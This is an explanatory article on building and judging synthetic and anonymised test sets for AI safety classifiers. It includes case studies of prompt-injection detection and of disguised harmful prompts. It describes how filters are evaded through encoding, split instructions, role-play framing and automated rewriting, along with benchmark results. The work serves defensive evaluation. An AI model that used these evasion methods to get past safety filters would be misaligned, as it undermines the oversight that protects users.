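# Synthetic and anonymised test sets for safety classifiers, and how well they represent real attacks

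## What safety classifiers do and why their tests use invented or anonymised attacks

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable under a stated policy. Online services run these classifiers on posts and chat messages. Companies that offer AI chatbots run them on users' messages, the chatbot's answers, or both. Researchers also call them guard models, guardrails or moderators.

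Developers measure a safety classifier with a test set, a collection of texts (test items) that each carry the label the classifier should give. They want to know how the classifier will do on its deployment traffic, the texts it meets in actual use. How well a test score predicts this depends on the test set's representativeness, the extent to which results on it carry over to a named population of traffic. Many test sets contain no traffic, only synthetic items that a person, a template or a language model produced for the test. Others contain anonymised records, which are real texts with identifying personal details removed or replaced.

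*Persona Guardrail* (2026) presents a filter for AI agents (chatbots that also carry out tasks). Of its 2,180 test messages, 2,076 are synthetic and the other 104 come from an earlier public benchmark. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) instead builds its test sets for six new threats from real production traffic, with a few acceptable texts added where the traffic supplied too few. This was possible because its team had a classifier running in a live product, and few outsiders have access to such traffic.

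### From text to decision

A safety classifier usually returns a number, and a separate rule turns the number into a decision. The input to the classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) is a short written policy, then the user's prompt, then the chatbot's response, and the output is a probability that the response is unsafe. *Shieldstral* (2026) puts the policy as a yes/no question about the text. The model gives the answers "yes" and "no" raw scores z_yes and z_no, and the safety score is

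s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

which always lies between 0 and 1.

The decision rule compares the score with a threshold. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a prompt counts as harmful if its score p is at least τ, which is 0.25 by default; *Shieldstral* uses 0.5. Neither value means much outside its own model. In any model, lowering τ can only add flags, so the classifier catches at least as many harmful texts but also wrongly flags at least as many acceptable ones. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for Bangla, therefore has two thresholds, 0.43 for its experiments and 0.35 for operators who want to miss fewer harmful prompts. The filter can also send a prompt to review instead of refusing or allowing it. This happens when the score is below the threshold but the classifier's most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less.

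Graded outputs need a cut-off too. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service rates the severity of text in each category of harm, and Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, block anything rated Medium or above. The model Qwen3Guard has a "Controversial" label as well as one for unsafe text, and *AdaGuard* (2026) counts "Controversial" as harmful when scoring the model. A tester who counted that label as acceptable would get different results from the same outputs.

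The policy defines "harmful", and policies differ. *HaloGuard 2.0* classes refusals, warnings and academic or defensive discussion as safe, and practical help towards a harmful act as unsafe, even when the response opens with a refusal. *Shieldstral* pairs the same training text with different questions, so that a passage describing one kind of harm gets a "yes" under the matching question and a "no" under a question about a neighbouring kind. The stated reason is that material suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do damage on a mental-health platform. Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier made a similar point in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023), noting that a sentence they would label as a violent threat may be unobjectionable in fiction.

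A label is right or wrong only relative to a policy, so testing a classifier against somebody else's policy can mislead. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI compared their classifier with Perspective API, a comment-moderation tool from the Google unit Jigsaw. OpenAI's classifier did better on every comparable category of a test set labelled under OpenAI's policy, but Perspective did better on four of the five categories in Jigsaw's data.

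### Four measures from one table

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, of which 200 are harmful, and a classifier produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags (150 of 200, or 75%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags (40 of 800, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (150 of 190, or about 79%). Prevalence is the share of all texts that are harmful (200 of 1,000, or 20%). Many papers report a single figure called F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 77% in this example.

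In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat in games popular with children, the best model for identifying harmful messages had a recall of 72.4%, so it missed slightly more than one in four of them. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as harmful texts become rarer, even if the classifier has not changed.

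### Why real attacks are hard to use

The most serious kinds of harmful text are very rare. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, a tester who wanted 100 examples of hateful threats would have to read nearly 600,000 randomly drawn prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Because such messages are so rare, OpenAI also tests on conversations chosen for their difficulty, and says that the error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic.

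General abuse is more common, though the measured rate depends heavily on the detector. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) ran several detectors over chatbot conversations and found that 4.96% of user turns were flagged by at least one. The detectors mostly flagged different turns. The harassment categories of a moderation classifier flagged only 10.2% of the turns that a word list flagged. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, between 6.8% and 9.7% of conversations contain toxic text from the user, depending on the detector. The rate of abuse that a test set would need to match real traffic is therefore uncertain.

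Real records also contain personal data. Markov and colleagues masked potentially identifying details before using production texts, obtained consent from the customers concerned, and left production data out of the dataset they released. Masking makes it harder to link a record back to a particular person, but not impossible.

A log of a successful attack also shows the next attacker how to do it, and may contain dangerous information if it includes the chatbot's answer. Collecting or possessing some records of this sort is an offence under British law. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security*, a guidance page for staff and students, explains that the Terrorism Act 2000 covers information likely to be useful to a person preparing an act of terrorism. Universities UK, which represents British universities, warns that researchers who circulate such material carelessly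 risk arrest and prosecution, and recommends that they register and store it through their university's ethics procedures.

The prohibition is strictest for child sexual abuse material. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, explain in *Position* that in the United States reporting hotlines and law enforcement may hold this material, but the public may not, and AI developers may do so only under narrow exceptions. As a result, no standard evaluation sets exist, and developers either test on harmless stand-ins for the forbidden concept or skip the test.

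Kale and colleagues write mainly about images, but the law also covers text. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes an existing offence of possessing any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. A text classifier's test set could easily include such an item. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the government conceded that the law either blocked companies from testing whether an AI model could produce prohibited material or exposed them to serious legal risk. The 2026 Act lets ministers authorise such testing. That power concerns what generative models can do, and it is less clear how much it helps someone who wants to keep abusive prompts for testing a filter.

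Developers keep much of the remaining evidence private. Markov and colleagues had a test set drawn from production traffic but withheld it "for privacy and legal reasons". Hu and colleagues kept their internal labels and data private and published a parallel experiment on public data. The internal and public experiments use different datasets, chatbots, labels and filters, so outsiders can check the direction of the findings but not the rates. Kale and colleagues observe that developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of their child-safety safeguards.

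Rarity is the only obstacle on this list that can be overcome with effort. A company with enough traffic can find rare attacks by searching it cleverly, but this doesn't make the text of those attacks lawful to hold or safe to publish.

### From collected to invented

Testers can get round these obstacles in several ways, which differ in how close the test text is to a real attack. An anonymised record is the closest, because somebody typed it and only the identifying details have changed. An altered record is a real attack that the tester has rewritten, perhaps by paraphrasing it or moving it to another topic. Text modelled on records is new text that a person or a language model writes to resemble real attacks they have looked at. Text invented from background knowledge is the furthest from a real attack, because it is based on somebody's idea of what attackers do and not on any particular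 record.

A legal taxonomy cuts the range at slightly different points. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, use "synthetic" broadly enough to take in disguised real data, and they distinguish three kinds:

- *Transformed data* modifies collected data while preserving chosen statistical properties, ordinarily to hide details. Anonymised records belong here, as do records that a tester altered for privacy.
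- *Augmented data* adds to a collected dataset, using assumptions about what the collection missed. Text modelled on records fits, and so does a record rewritten to make a new variant of an attack.
- *Simulated data* rests almost entirely on background knowledge. This is the fully invented attack.

The taxonomy concerns data in general, with job applications as its running example, so the fit to test items is approximate.

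Cofone and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind synthetic data matter at least as much as its connection to collected data, so data closer to real records isn't necessarily better. Simulated games of Go can be sound without any collected games, because the rules are known, while data built directly on real records can be badly wrong if the builder generalises from them incorrectly. They note that three data points might come from a line, a parabola or a triangle, and the choice makes a big difference to everything filled in between. Filling gaps can also create false confidence, since the enlarged dataset looks complete. Assumptions can also become outdated if the world changes and the generating method doesn't.

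Attackers meet this standard poorly because they follow no fixed rules and change their methods when a filter starts to catch them. Whoever invents attacks has to decide which attack families (groups of attacks that hide harmful intent in the same general way) to include, how many of each, and how a real user would phrase them. Each decision is an assumption about people the inventor may never have observed. The internal test set of Hu and colleagues is an unusually careful example. Trained annotators wrote prompts for 1,250 conversations to cover four categories of harm and four levels of severity, without drawing on traffic or earlier benchmarks, and two annotators independently labelled 571 of the conversations. This work supports the labels, but it cannot establish that users write hateful or violent prompts the way the annotators did. Hu and colleagues do not claim that it does. They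 deliberately made the set rich in harm and do not treat its rates as estimates of rates in production.

*Persona Guardrail* derives its test labels from the same written list of permitted requests that the filter enforces. This usefully keeps the labels consistent with the policy, but it assumes that the list is safe. If the list permits something dangerous, the filter will let it through and the test will score that as correct.

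A test set closer to real records is still useful because it leaves the tester less to guess, but the tester should state the guesses that remain. Cofone and colleagues want disclosures about where synthetic data came from to include the assumptions used in making it, and this makes sense for test sets too.

### From moderating posts to moderating conversations

Invented text was first used in this field largely as training material. In a paper OpenAI first released in 2022, Markov and colleagues describe how the company combined it with real traffic. The team drew production texts at random, masked personal details and scored them with its current classifier. It then used active learning to choose the texts most worth having people label. Some were random, some had high scores, and some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least sure. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were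 undesired, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. For hateful threats, the share was 22 times as high as in the random sample.

Where traffic still supplied too few examples, the team used GPT-3 to invent them. The model wrote texts from hand-made templates for categories with no data, and imitations of real examples for categories that stayed scarce. The team added another 69,000 curated synthetic examples to correct known weaknesses. Some of these applied the same insulting sentence to a group of people and to an object, so that the classifier would stop treating the name of a group as hateful in itself. Performance got worse, however, when the team added twice as much uncurated synthetic text as it had labelled training data.

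One of the paper's experiments compares training data from different sources, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On real production texts about self-harm, a classifier trained on public data alone scored 0.063. Adding the 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.621. The synthetic examples helped more with hateful content, raising the score from 0.417 to 0.551, but the production texts again helped more, raising it to 0.843. These results concern training data rather than test sets, but they are a reason for caution about using text from other sources in place of real traffic.

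OpenAI released a smaller public test set in place of its production one. Bassani and Sanchez (2024) included it among the 40 datasets in *GuardBench*, a collection for AI conversations. They assembled the collection because the older social-media datasets no longer fitted. People write differently to a chatbot than on a forum, and chatbots write differently from people. The harms in AI conversations are also broader, including weapons and cyberattacks, while the older datasets mostly covered hate and discrimination.

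Bassani and Sanchez list 15 of the 40 datasets as written by language models, 13 as written by people, 3 as produced from templates, and 9 as mixed. These counts are rough, because they list OpenAI's public dataset as human-written, although Markov and colleagues say it includes model-generated text. In 19 of the 40 datasets, every item is unsafe, so these can be used to measure recall but not false positives. The collection also leaves out disguised attacks and keeps only the plain harmful requests underneath them, so a high score on it is not evidence that a classifier can recognise disguised attacks.

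A classifier's test score can also misrepresent its performance in use if its training data contains test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in popular public attack collections, which rely on dated, repetitive templates that many classifiers have already learned to recognise.

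Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of texts used to train or test a classifier and the mix it receives in use. Markov and colleagues saw this when classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic. This was probably because the public texts were short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while production prompts were much longer and often included worked examples for the model to follow.

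## How synthetic test items are generated

Testers who have no real attacks to use must generate synthetic ones. They decide what counts as harmful and which harms and situations to cover, then write the text, discard bad items and choose the final mix. The details vary by project, but a kind of harm or speaker left out at an early step will be missing from all the later ones.

### From a policy to a finished set

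Generating test items begins with a written policy. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 150 policies for *Poly-Guard*, ranging from social-media conduct rules to guidance on AI in finance. They used GPT-4o to turn these into over 400 risk categories and over 1,000 specific rules.

A language model can also supply the list of harms. In *AART*, a Google project, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) asked a model to list concepts under a policy on dangerous activities, and its list included credit card fraud and animal cruelty. The model then listed regions and the kinds of text a user might request, such as a stand-up routine or a Wikipedia article. These details, called scenario attributes, turn a topic into a particular request. Later projects add the speaker and the speaker's purpose. A developer can edit the lists and decide how many items each entry should get. The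 program then picks a combination of attributes for each harm, and the model writes a prompt to fit. The program tags each item with the harm and attributes it used, which makes gaps in the test set easier to spot.

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, arrange the attributes in taxonomies, which are trees that run from broad categories to specific ones. A deeper tree gives finer control but also more chances to miss something. In their running example, a set of stories about cats, if the model omits "big wild cats" near the top, no lion or tiger will appear further down. To reduce such omissions, they ask the model for sub-categories several times and then have it criticise and repair the combined list.

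The number of items also affects coverage and variety. If the trees yield 200 combinations, a set of 100 items can cover at most half of them. A set of 800 can have four items per combination, but items that a model writes separately to the same requirements become more and more alike. To avoid this, Davidson and colleagues have the model write several instructions at once and then keep a sample of them. For very large sets, they show the model its earlier attempts instead.

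Filtering usually means asking a model whether each item is what it was supposed to be. For the test sets in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), seven models vote on every item, and an item stays if at least four call it risky or at least four call it benign. This filter is weaker than it sounds, because one label always gets at least four votes when all seven models choose a label. An item can fail only if some model gives neither answer. Items on which the models split four to three stay in, and the majority can be wrong.

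The last step is choosing the mix of risky and benign items. *SingGuard-NSFA* uses different templates for its test and training items, and its larger test set has 29,474 risky items and 33,957 benign ones. This near-even split gives plenty of examples of both kinds, but it is very different from OpenAI's traffic, where OpenAI found that the gravest harms made up only fractions of a percent.

### Handwriting, templates and language models

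People wrote test items by hand before language models could write usable ones. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where each test checks one specific behaviour. They collected 59 candidate behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that filters catch people who quote hate speech to object to it, so one test checks for this. Of the 29 tests in the final suite, 18 contain different expressions of hate and 11 contain harmless texts that share words or form with hateful ones.

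The team wrote 406 cases individually and generated another 3,495 from 460 templates with blanks for a slur or the name of one of seven groups. Five annotators labelled every case. The team dropped 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, and all other cases from the same templates. This left 3,728 cases.

A suite like this can locate faults that an overall accuracy figure would hide. Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-moderation tool, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 3.8% of the non-hateful cases that negate a hateful statement, for example by saying that no member of a group deserves to die. But the cases average fewer than nine words, and the team left out humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. Röttger and colleagues say that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and they want developers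 to test on real hate speech as well. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages but dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the new languages had no direct equivalent.

In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) objected that the templates were too simple and treated every group alike, although people attack immigrants and transgender people in different terms. They had GPT-3.5 write cases for 24 of the 29 tests. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, then checked that each case had the right label and fitted its test. Of 5,874 candidates, 4,731 passed. In a sample that an expert reviewed, 88.6% of the cases that passed fitted their test, compared with 83.3% before filtering.

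The new cases were less repetitive in wording than the templated ones and exposed different weaknesses. The classifier HateBERT did worse on the new cases in 13 of the 24 tests and worse on the templated ones in 8. Jin and colleagues argue that the new cases are also more natural, because another language model predicted their text better (an average perplexity of 21.5, against 67.5 for the templated cases). This is weak evidence, since one language model's text should be fairly predictable to another, whether or not people write that way.

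Jin and colleagues told the model what each case should do. In free generation, the model gets only a topic or a policy and decides the rest. Generation grounded in documents ties each item to a written source. Kang and colleagues, for example, give a model one rule at a time and ask for a text that breaks it, then ask for a rewrite that stays on the subject but complies. They use models with weak safety training or none, probably because safety training can make a model unwilling to write such texts. Jin and colleagues found that Llama 2 held back from writing anything related to hate speech. Grounding items in rules can show that a test set covers the policy, but not that it covers what attackers do, because a rule states what is forbidden and not how people go about it.

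Each method narrows the variety of the finished set:

- *Handwriting* limits the set to what the writers and their informants thought of. If the writers also insist on undisputed labels, as Röttger and colleagues did, the borderline cases disappear.
- *Templates* repeat themselves. In *HateCheck* each template accounts for seven or eight cases on average, and these differ only in the words that fill the blanks.
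- *Free generation* clusters around typical outputs, a problem that *BARRED* (2026) describes as a key challenge for synthetic data. Pushing harder for harmful text can make it worse. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make its answers more toxic or less truthful, and the answers became less varied as the adjustment grew stronger.
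- *Attribute lists* don't guarantee an even spread. In the demonstration set of Radharapu and colleagues, five entries (Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia) made up 53.4% of all mentions of regions, and 13 kinds of text appeared only once each. The team had left the model's lists unedited for the demonstration, and a developer could rebalance them.
- *Grounding in documents* leaves out harms that nobody has written up yet.
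- *Filtering* removes some subjects more than others. In *GPT-HateCheck*, cases involving negation or innocent double meanings were among the likeliest to fail the check. Many of them were simply bad items, but classifiers also find these subjects hard, so the filter thinned out the set where it was most useful.

### NodeSyn

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang et al., 2026) describes a Google system that combines several of these methods, and its results show how easily a harder test set can be mistaken for a more realistic one. The system starts with a three-level taxonomy, in which a language model proposes the top two levels and specialists correct them. When eleven researchers reviewed these levels, their agreement was 90% or higher. They disagreed much more about the specific terms on the third level, so the team tuned a model to produce those. The tuning data were 2,576 examples in five languages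 from experts, with 80% used for training and the rest for checking.

Tuning raised the average Jaccard similarity between the model's terms and the experts' from 0.54 to 0.70. Jaccard similarity is the number of terms two lists share divided by the number of distinct terms across both. In a blind review of topics in education and culture, reviewers gave the tuned model an average accuracy score of 88% and the untuned model 60%. Tuning only makes the model's choices more like the experts', so it doesn't settle the experts' disagreements about the third level.

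The system next searches for published sources on each topic and extracts the countries, occupations and social groups they mention. A template then combines the topic, group, country and purpose into a request for test queries. The choice of group can rest on little evidence, since one of the prompts used for the experiments is just a question about which three groups of people would be most relevant to a topic, with doctors, patients and researchers among its examples. Rashid and colleagues warn that the search step can produce invented information.

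The NodeSyn paper compares its generated queries with human-written ones from earlier datasets and with generic synthetic ones from a plain prompt. Four unnamed chatbots answered all the queries, and another model rated the answers. On self-harm, NodeSyn's queries drew the most unsafe answers from every chatbot. The largest relative gap was 9.9% against 1.9% for the human-written queries. On medical advice, the two rates were nearly equal for one chatbot (32.3% against 31.8%). The third level of the taxonomy modestly raised the average rate of unsafe answers on self-harm, from 13.8% to 16.5%.

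The team also gave the queries alone to three safety classifiers. The table shows the share of self-harm queries that each one judged safe.

| Classifier | NodeSyn | Human-written | Generic synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.95% | 29.61% | 35.63% |
| B | 56.35% | 13.69% | 11.25% |
| C | 47.13% | 40.33% | 2.00% |

Rashid and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have critical deficiencies and that their own queries reflect authentic social contexts. Neither follows from these figures.

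A classifier's miss rate on a test set depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of blunt harmful queries and 60% of indirect ones. It will miss 15% of a set with nine blunt queries for every indirect one, and 55% of a set with the proportions reversed, even if every query is realistic. Which figure is closer to the miss rate in deployment depends on the proportions in deployment traffic, which this experiment did not measure. A tester could always raise the miss rate by adding more of whatever the classifier gets wrong, including queries no user would write.

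It is also unclear how many of the queries judged safe were really harmful. Human reviewers checked that the queries were relevant to the subject, which doesn't establish that each one broke the policy. For one chatbot, the queries that led to the most unsafe answers came from two invented groups of speakers: researchers asking about the severity of injuries, and healthcare professionals asking about social isolation. A classifier is probably right to pass a clinician's question about an isolated patient. The medical results have a similar problem. Failure there meant answering without a disclaimer, and questions about malpractice liability were among the largest sources of failure, but a legal question may not need a medical disclaimer.

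The human-written set is also an imperfect basis for comparison. For self-harm, Rashid and colleagues cite a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social-media forums. If the items are forum posts, many will express distress openly, and a classifier will catch them more easily than it would catch a question to a chatbot. Some of the difference between 13.69% and 56.35% could then come from comparing two kinds of writing.

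NodeSyn is still useful for finding faults. It found unsafe answers that the generic queries missed, and its tags help developers trace them to a topic or type of speaker. But developers cannot use it to estimate how often those faults occur in use.

### Akhi's prompt-injection set

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a synthetic set with the narrower aim of removing clues that let a classifier guess the label without understanding the text. Prompt injection is an attempt to override the instructions an application gives its language model, often by hiding new instructions in a document the model has to read. In many datasets, the injected instruction always appears in the same place or uses the same few words, so a classifier can learn those patterns instead of what the text means.

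Akhi wrote 12 task templates, such as summarising or translating a text, and 48 short documents on everyday subjects. Each of the main prompts combines one task, one document and one added instruction, placed either inside the quoted document or after it. The label depends on the instruction's purpose. An attempt to hijack the model is malicious in either place, while a note asking a colleague to correct a due date is benign. Labelling every instruction inside the document malicious and every instruction after it benign would be correct for only 54.4% of these prompts, so position alone is a poor guide to the label. Standalone attacks, ordinary questions and other additions bring the set to 5,441 prompts.

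Akhi then trained the same classifier, a small language model called DeBERTa-v3, under two arrangements. In the first, the test set was a random tenth of the training pool, and the classifier scored 100%. The test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts, and 70.1% of them began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. Every attack family in the test set had also appeared in training. The perfect score therefore shows little more than that the classifier can recognise familiar text.

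In the second arrangement, Akhi kept three attack families out of training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. The documents and inserted instructions were also new, but in repeat runs the classifier still caught every attack from the families it had trained on. It caught only 18.2% of encoded attacks. So the shared templates help explain why the first test was too easy, but the drop in the second came mainly from the missing families.

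Even 75.5% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 1,229 test prompts, 811 are attacks, so a rule that calls every prompt malicious scores 66.0%. The rule's F1 is 79.5%, higher than the classifier's 77.9%, but it would block every legitimate user, whereas the classifier wrongly flagged only 24 of the 418 harmless prompts. The 66% baseline depends on the mix of prompts Akhi chose, and the same rule would score 1% if attacks made up 1% of the test.

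Akhi closed the gap by moving 24 encoded and split attacks into the training data. On the remaining attacks and the harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, and adding more examples didn't raise it further. Earlier attempts with a larger model or more of the same kind of training data as before hadn't helped. The improvement also held for attacks built from different templates than the 24 examples, so the classifier had not just memorised phrases.

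However, the classifier had also learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack, because the training data contained no harmless encoded text. Akhi wrote 200 further prompts with new structures, half of them harmless. After training on the 24 examples, the classifier's detection of encoded attacks in this group rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts it passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The main test couldn't reveal this problem because it had no harmless encoded prompts either. Akhi had separated position from intent but left encoding as a clue to intent. This is an easy mistake to make in a synthetic set, where a pattern exists only if the designer puts it there.

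ProtectAI's classifier did much better on the second arrangement, scoring 93.6% without any training on Akhi's data. The test is therefore hard mainly for classifiers trained without examples of those attack families. On a public set with 60 human-written injections, however, ProtectAI's classifier detected 36.7% and Akhi's detected 22.2%.

### Asking a model to spot the fakes

One way to check synthetic text is to test whether a second model can distinguish it from real text. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) builds this check into generation. The researchers work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, where they needed to train classifiers for a search tool and a customer chatbot. Their method produces training data, but a tester could also use it to generate test items.

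One language model, the generator, receives some real, harmless user queries and a description of what the classifier should block, and writes queries that fit that description. A second model, the discriminator, receives a real query and a synthetic one, predicts which is which and generates an explanation. A third model, the optimiser, uses those explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions so that the next batch has fewer of the features that distinguished synthetic queries from real ones. The cycle stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the optimiser detects no further gain.

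The cycle seems to improve the training data. Lakara and colleagues tested classifiers on real queries that people had labelled. For prompt injection, the test set had 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries. A classifier trained on data from the full cycle reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for one trained on data from a single pass through the generator. For off-topic queries, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45.

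The comparison can't show whether the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because all its real queries were harmless and all its synthetic ones were harmful. At best, a synthetic attack that the discriminator mistook for real had the style of an ordinary customer's query, and real attackers may not write like ordinary customers. When Lakara and colleagues let the discriminator's instructions change along with the generator's, the instructions shifted from identifying synthetic queries to identifying harmful ones, which always gave the right answer because only the synthetic queries were harmful. The team then kept the discriminator's instructions fixed. They do not report how often the discriminator mistook the final synthetic queries for real ones.

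A pass also depends on how good the judge is. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test, which trains a new classifier on real and synthetic conversations for each generator. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple trained judge told real users from simulated ones with 94.7% to 99.6% accuracy, across 20 language models playing the user in coding and writing tasks. Synthetic data that fails such a test may still be useful, since the judge may have picked up on something irrelevant to harm, such as length or punctuation.

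Even if every item in a test set is believable, the set can still leave out most of what people write. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) shows this with generated images of handwritten digits. As extra zeros gradually replaced the other nine digits, a measure of individual image quality stayed the same because the zeros were as good as before, while a measure designed to track coverage fell. The standard paired measures of quality and coverage did not change until the other digits were completely gone, although measures of the overall statistical distance between real and generated images rose.

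Synthetic text can also resemble real text while covering little of its range. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compares 3,137 synthetic notes with 62,901 real ones. By one measure, 69.0% of the synthetic notes fell within the range of the real ones, not far below the 80.6% found when real notes were compared with other real notes. But only 14.4% of the real notes fell within the range of the synthetic ones, against 80.0% in the real comparison. A second measure of coverage showed a smaller gap, 56.6% against 97.1%. Case notes are not attacks, but a set of synthetic attacks with the same profile would look convincing to anyone who read a sample of it, and a classifier could score well on it without being tested on much of what real attackers write.

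## Disguised variants, harmless look-alikes and correct labels

A plain request for something harmful is an easy test item, so testers add disguised variants and harmless look-alikes. The variants hide the same request and should keep the label "harmful". The look-alikes share its subject or wording but should be labelled "acceptable". Testers assume that these labels fit the changed text, but often they don't.

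### From one item to a set

Some disguises change the spelling of a request or encode it. Others leave the request readable but place it inside a story or role-play. In automated rewriting, a language model revises the request until a version works. Testers also use veiled wording, which hints at the request without stating it.

If every disguised text in a test set is harmful, a classifier can score well by flagging disguise itself, as Akhi's did with encoded prompts. Testers can prevent this by disguising harmless text too. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), each entry has a neutral text, a toxic text and a disguised version of each. Disguise is equally common under both labels, so the classifier can't use it to predict the right one.

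### Did the meaning survive?

A disguised variant that gets past a classifier is a missed attack only if its reader can still recover the harmful meaning. Rewriting can soften a request until nothing harmful remains, and heavy misspelling can make it unreadable, and in either case letting the text through is not a classification error.

Suppose a tester makes 100 variants of harmful prompts, and reviewers read them all without knowing what the classifier decided:

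| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful meaning recoverable | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Harmful meaning lost | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Without the review, the tester would report a miss rate of 40%. The real rate is 26 out of 80, or 32.5%. Reviewing only the 40 variants that got through would give 26 misses among 86 remaining variants, about 30%, because the six ruined variants that the classifier flagged would still count as correct detections. Some projects keep all the variants in the denominator, which here would give 26%. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this, and counts an evasion only when the harmful intent is still recognisable.

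The relevant reader is whoever receives the text, which is a person on a forum or the language model behind a chatbot. A language model may decode text that a person would find meaningless, so a human reviewer could wrongly discard a working attack.

A model used as the reviewer can reject accurate items. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) translated its training prompts into 46 languages and used a second model to check that the harmful ones kept their intent. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had confirmed as accurate. A tester who trusted the checker would have been left with almost no harmful Amharic items and might have concluded that the translations were bad. *HaloGuard 1.0* switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

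### BELLS

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, built a benchmark called BELLS from 990 plain prompts, with 330 each that were benign, borderline and harmful. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, with 30 prompts in each. They then made more than 5,000 disguised variants. Of the 4,165 variants that came from harmful prompts, 3,557 use a story or role-play, 548 change the spelling or encoding, and 60 come from automated rewriting.

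Because the three groups differ so much in size, a simple average would mostly measure how classifiers handle stories and role-play. BELLS therefore weights the groups at about 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11. Each automated rewrite then counts roughly nine times as much as each story or role-play prompt. The group weighted at 0.11 has only 60 items, which is a small sample for 11% of a recall figure.

The overall score is

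S = D/4 + P/4 + (1 − F)/2,

where D is recall on disguised harmful prompts, P is recall on plain harmful prompts and F is the false-positive rate on plain benign prompts. A classifier that flags everything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing, so a score of 0.65 is not far above useless.

The team compared five specialised products with six general language models, which it asked to label each prompt as harmful or benign. The table shows a selection of the results, with the two recall headings swapped because they appear to be the wrong way round in the published table. The published column headed as disguised prompts closely matches the paper's separate figures for plain ones.

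| System | Type | Recall, plain | Recall, disguised | False-positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

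All six general models scored higher than all five specialised products, and Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more than specialised training for detecting misuse. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Mistral Large, the lowest-scoring general model, beat NeMo by only 0.005, far less than the stated uncertainty in either score, and NeMo is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to detect attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and a blunt harmful question contains no such attempt. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in real use has to deal with both. That is useful advice for a buyer, but the near-zero recall on plain prompts mostly reflects that these products were built for a different job. The tests also date from January and February 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

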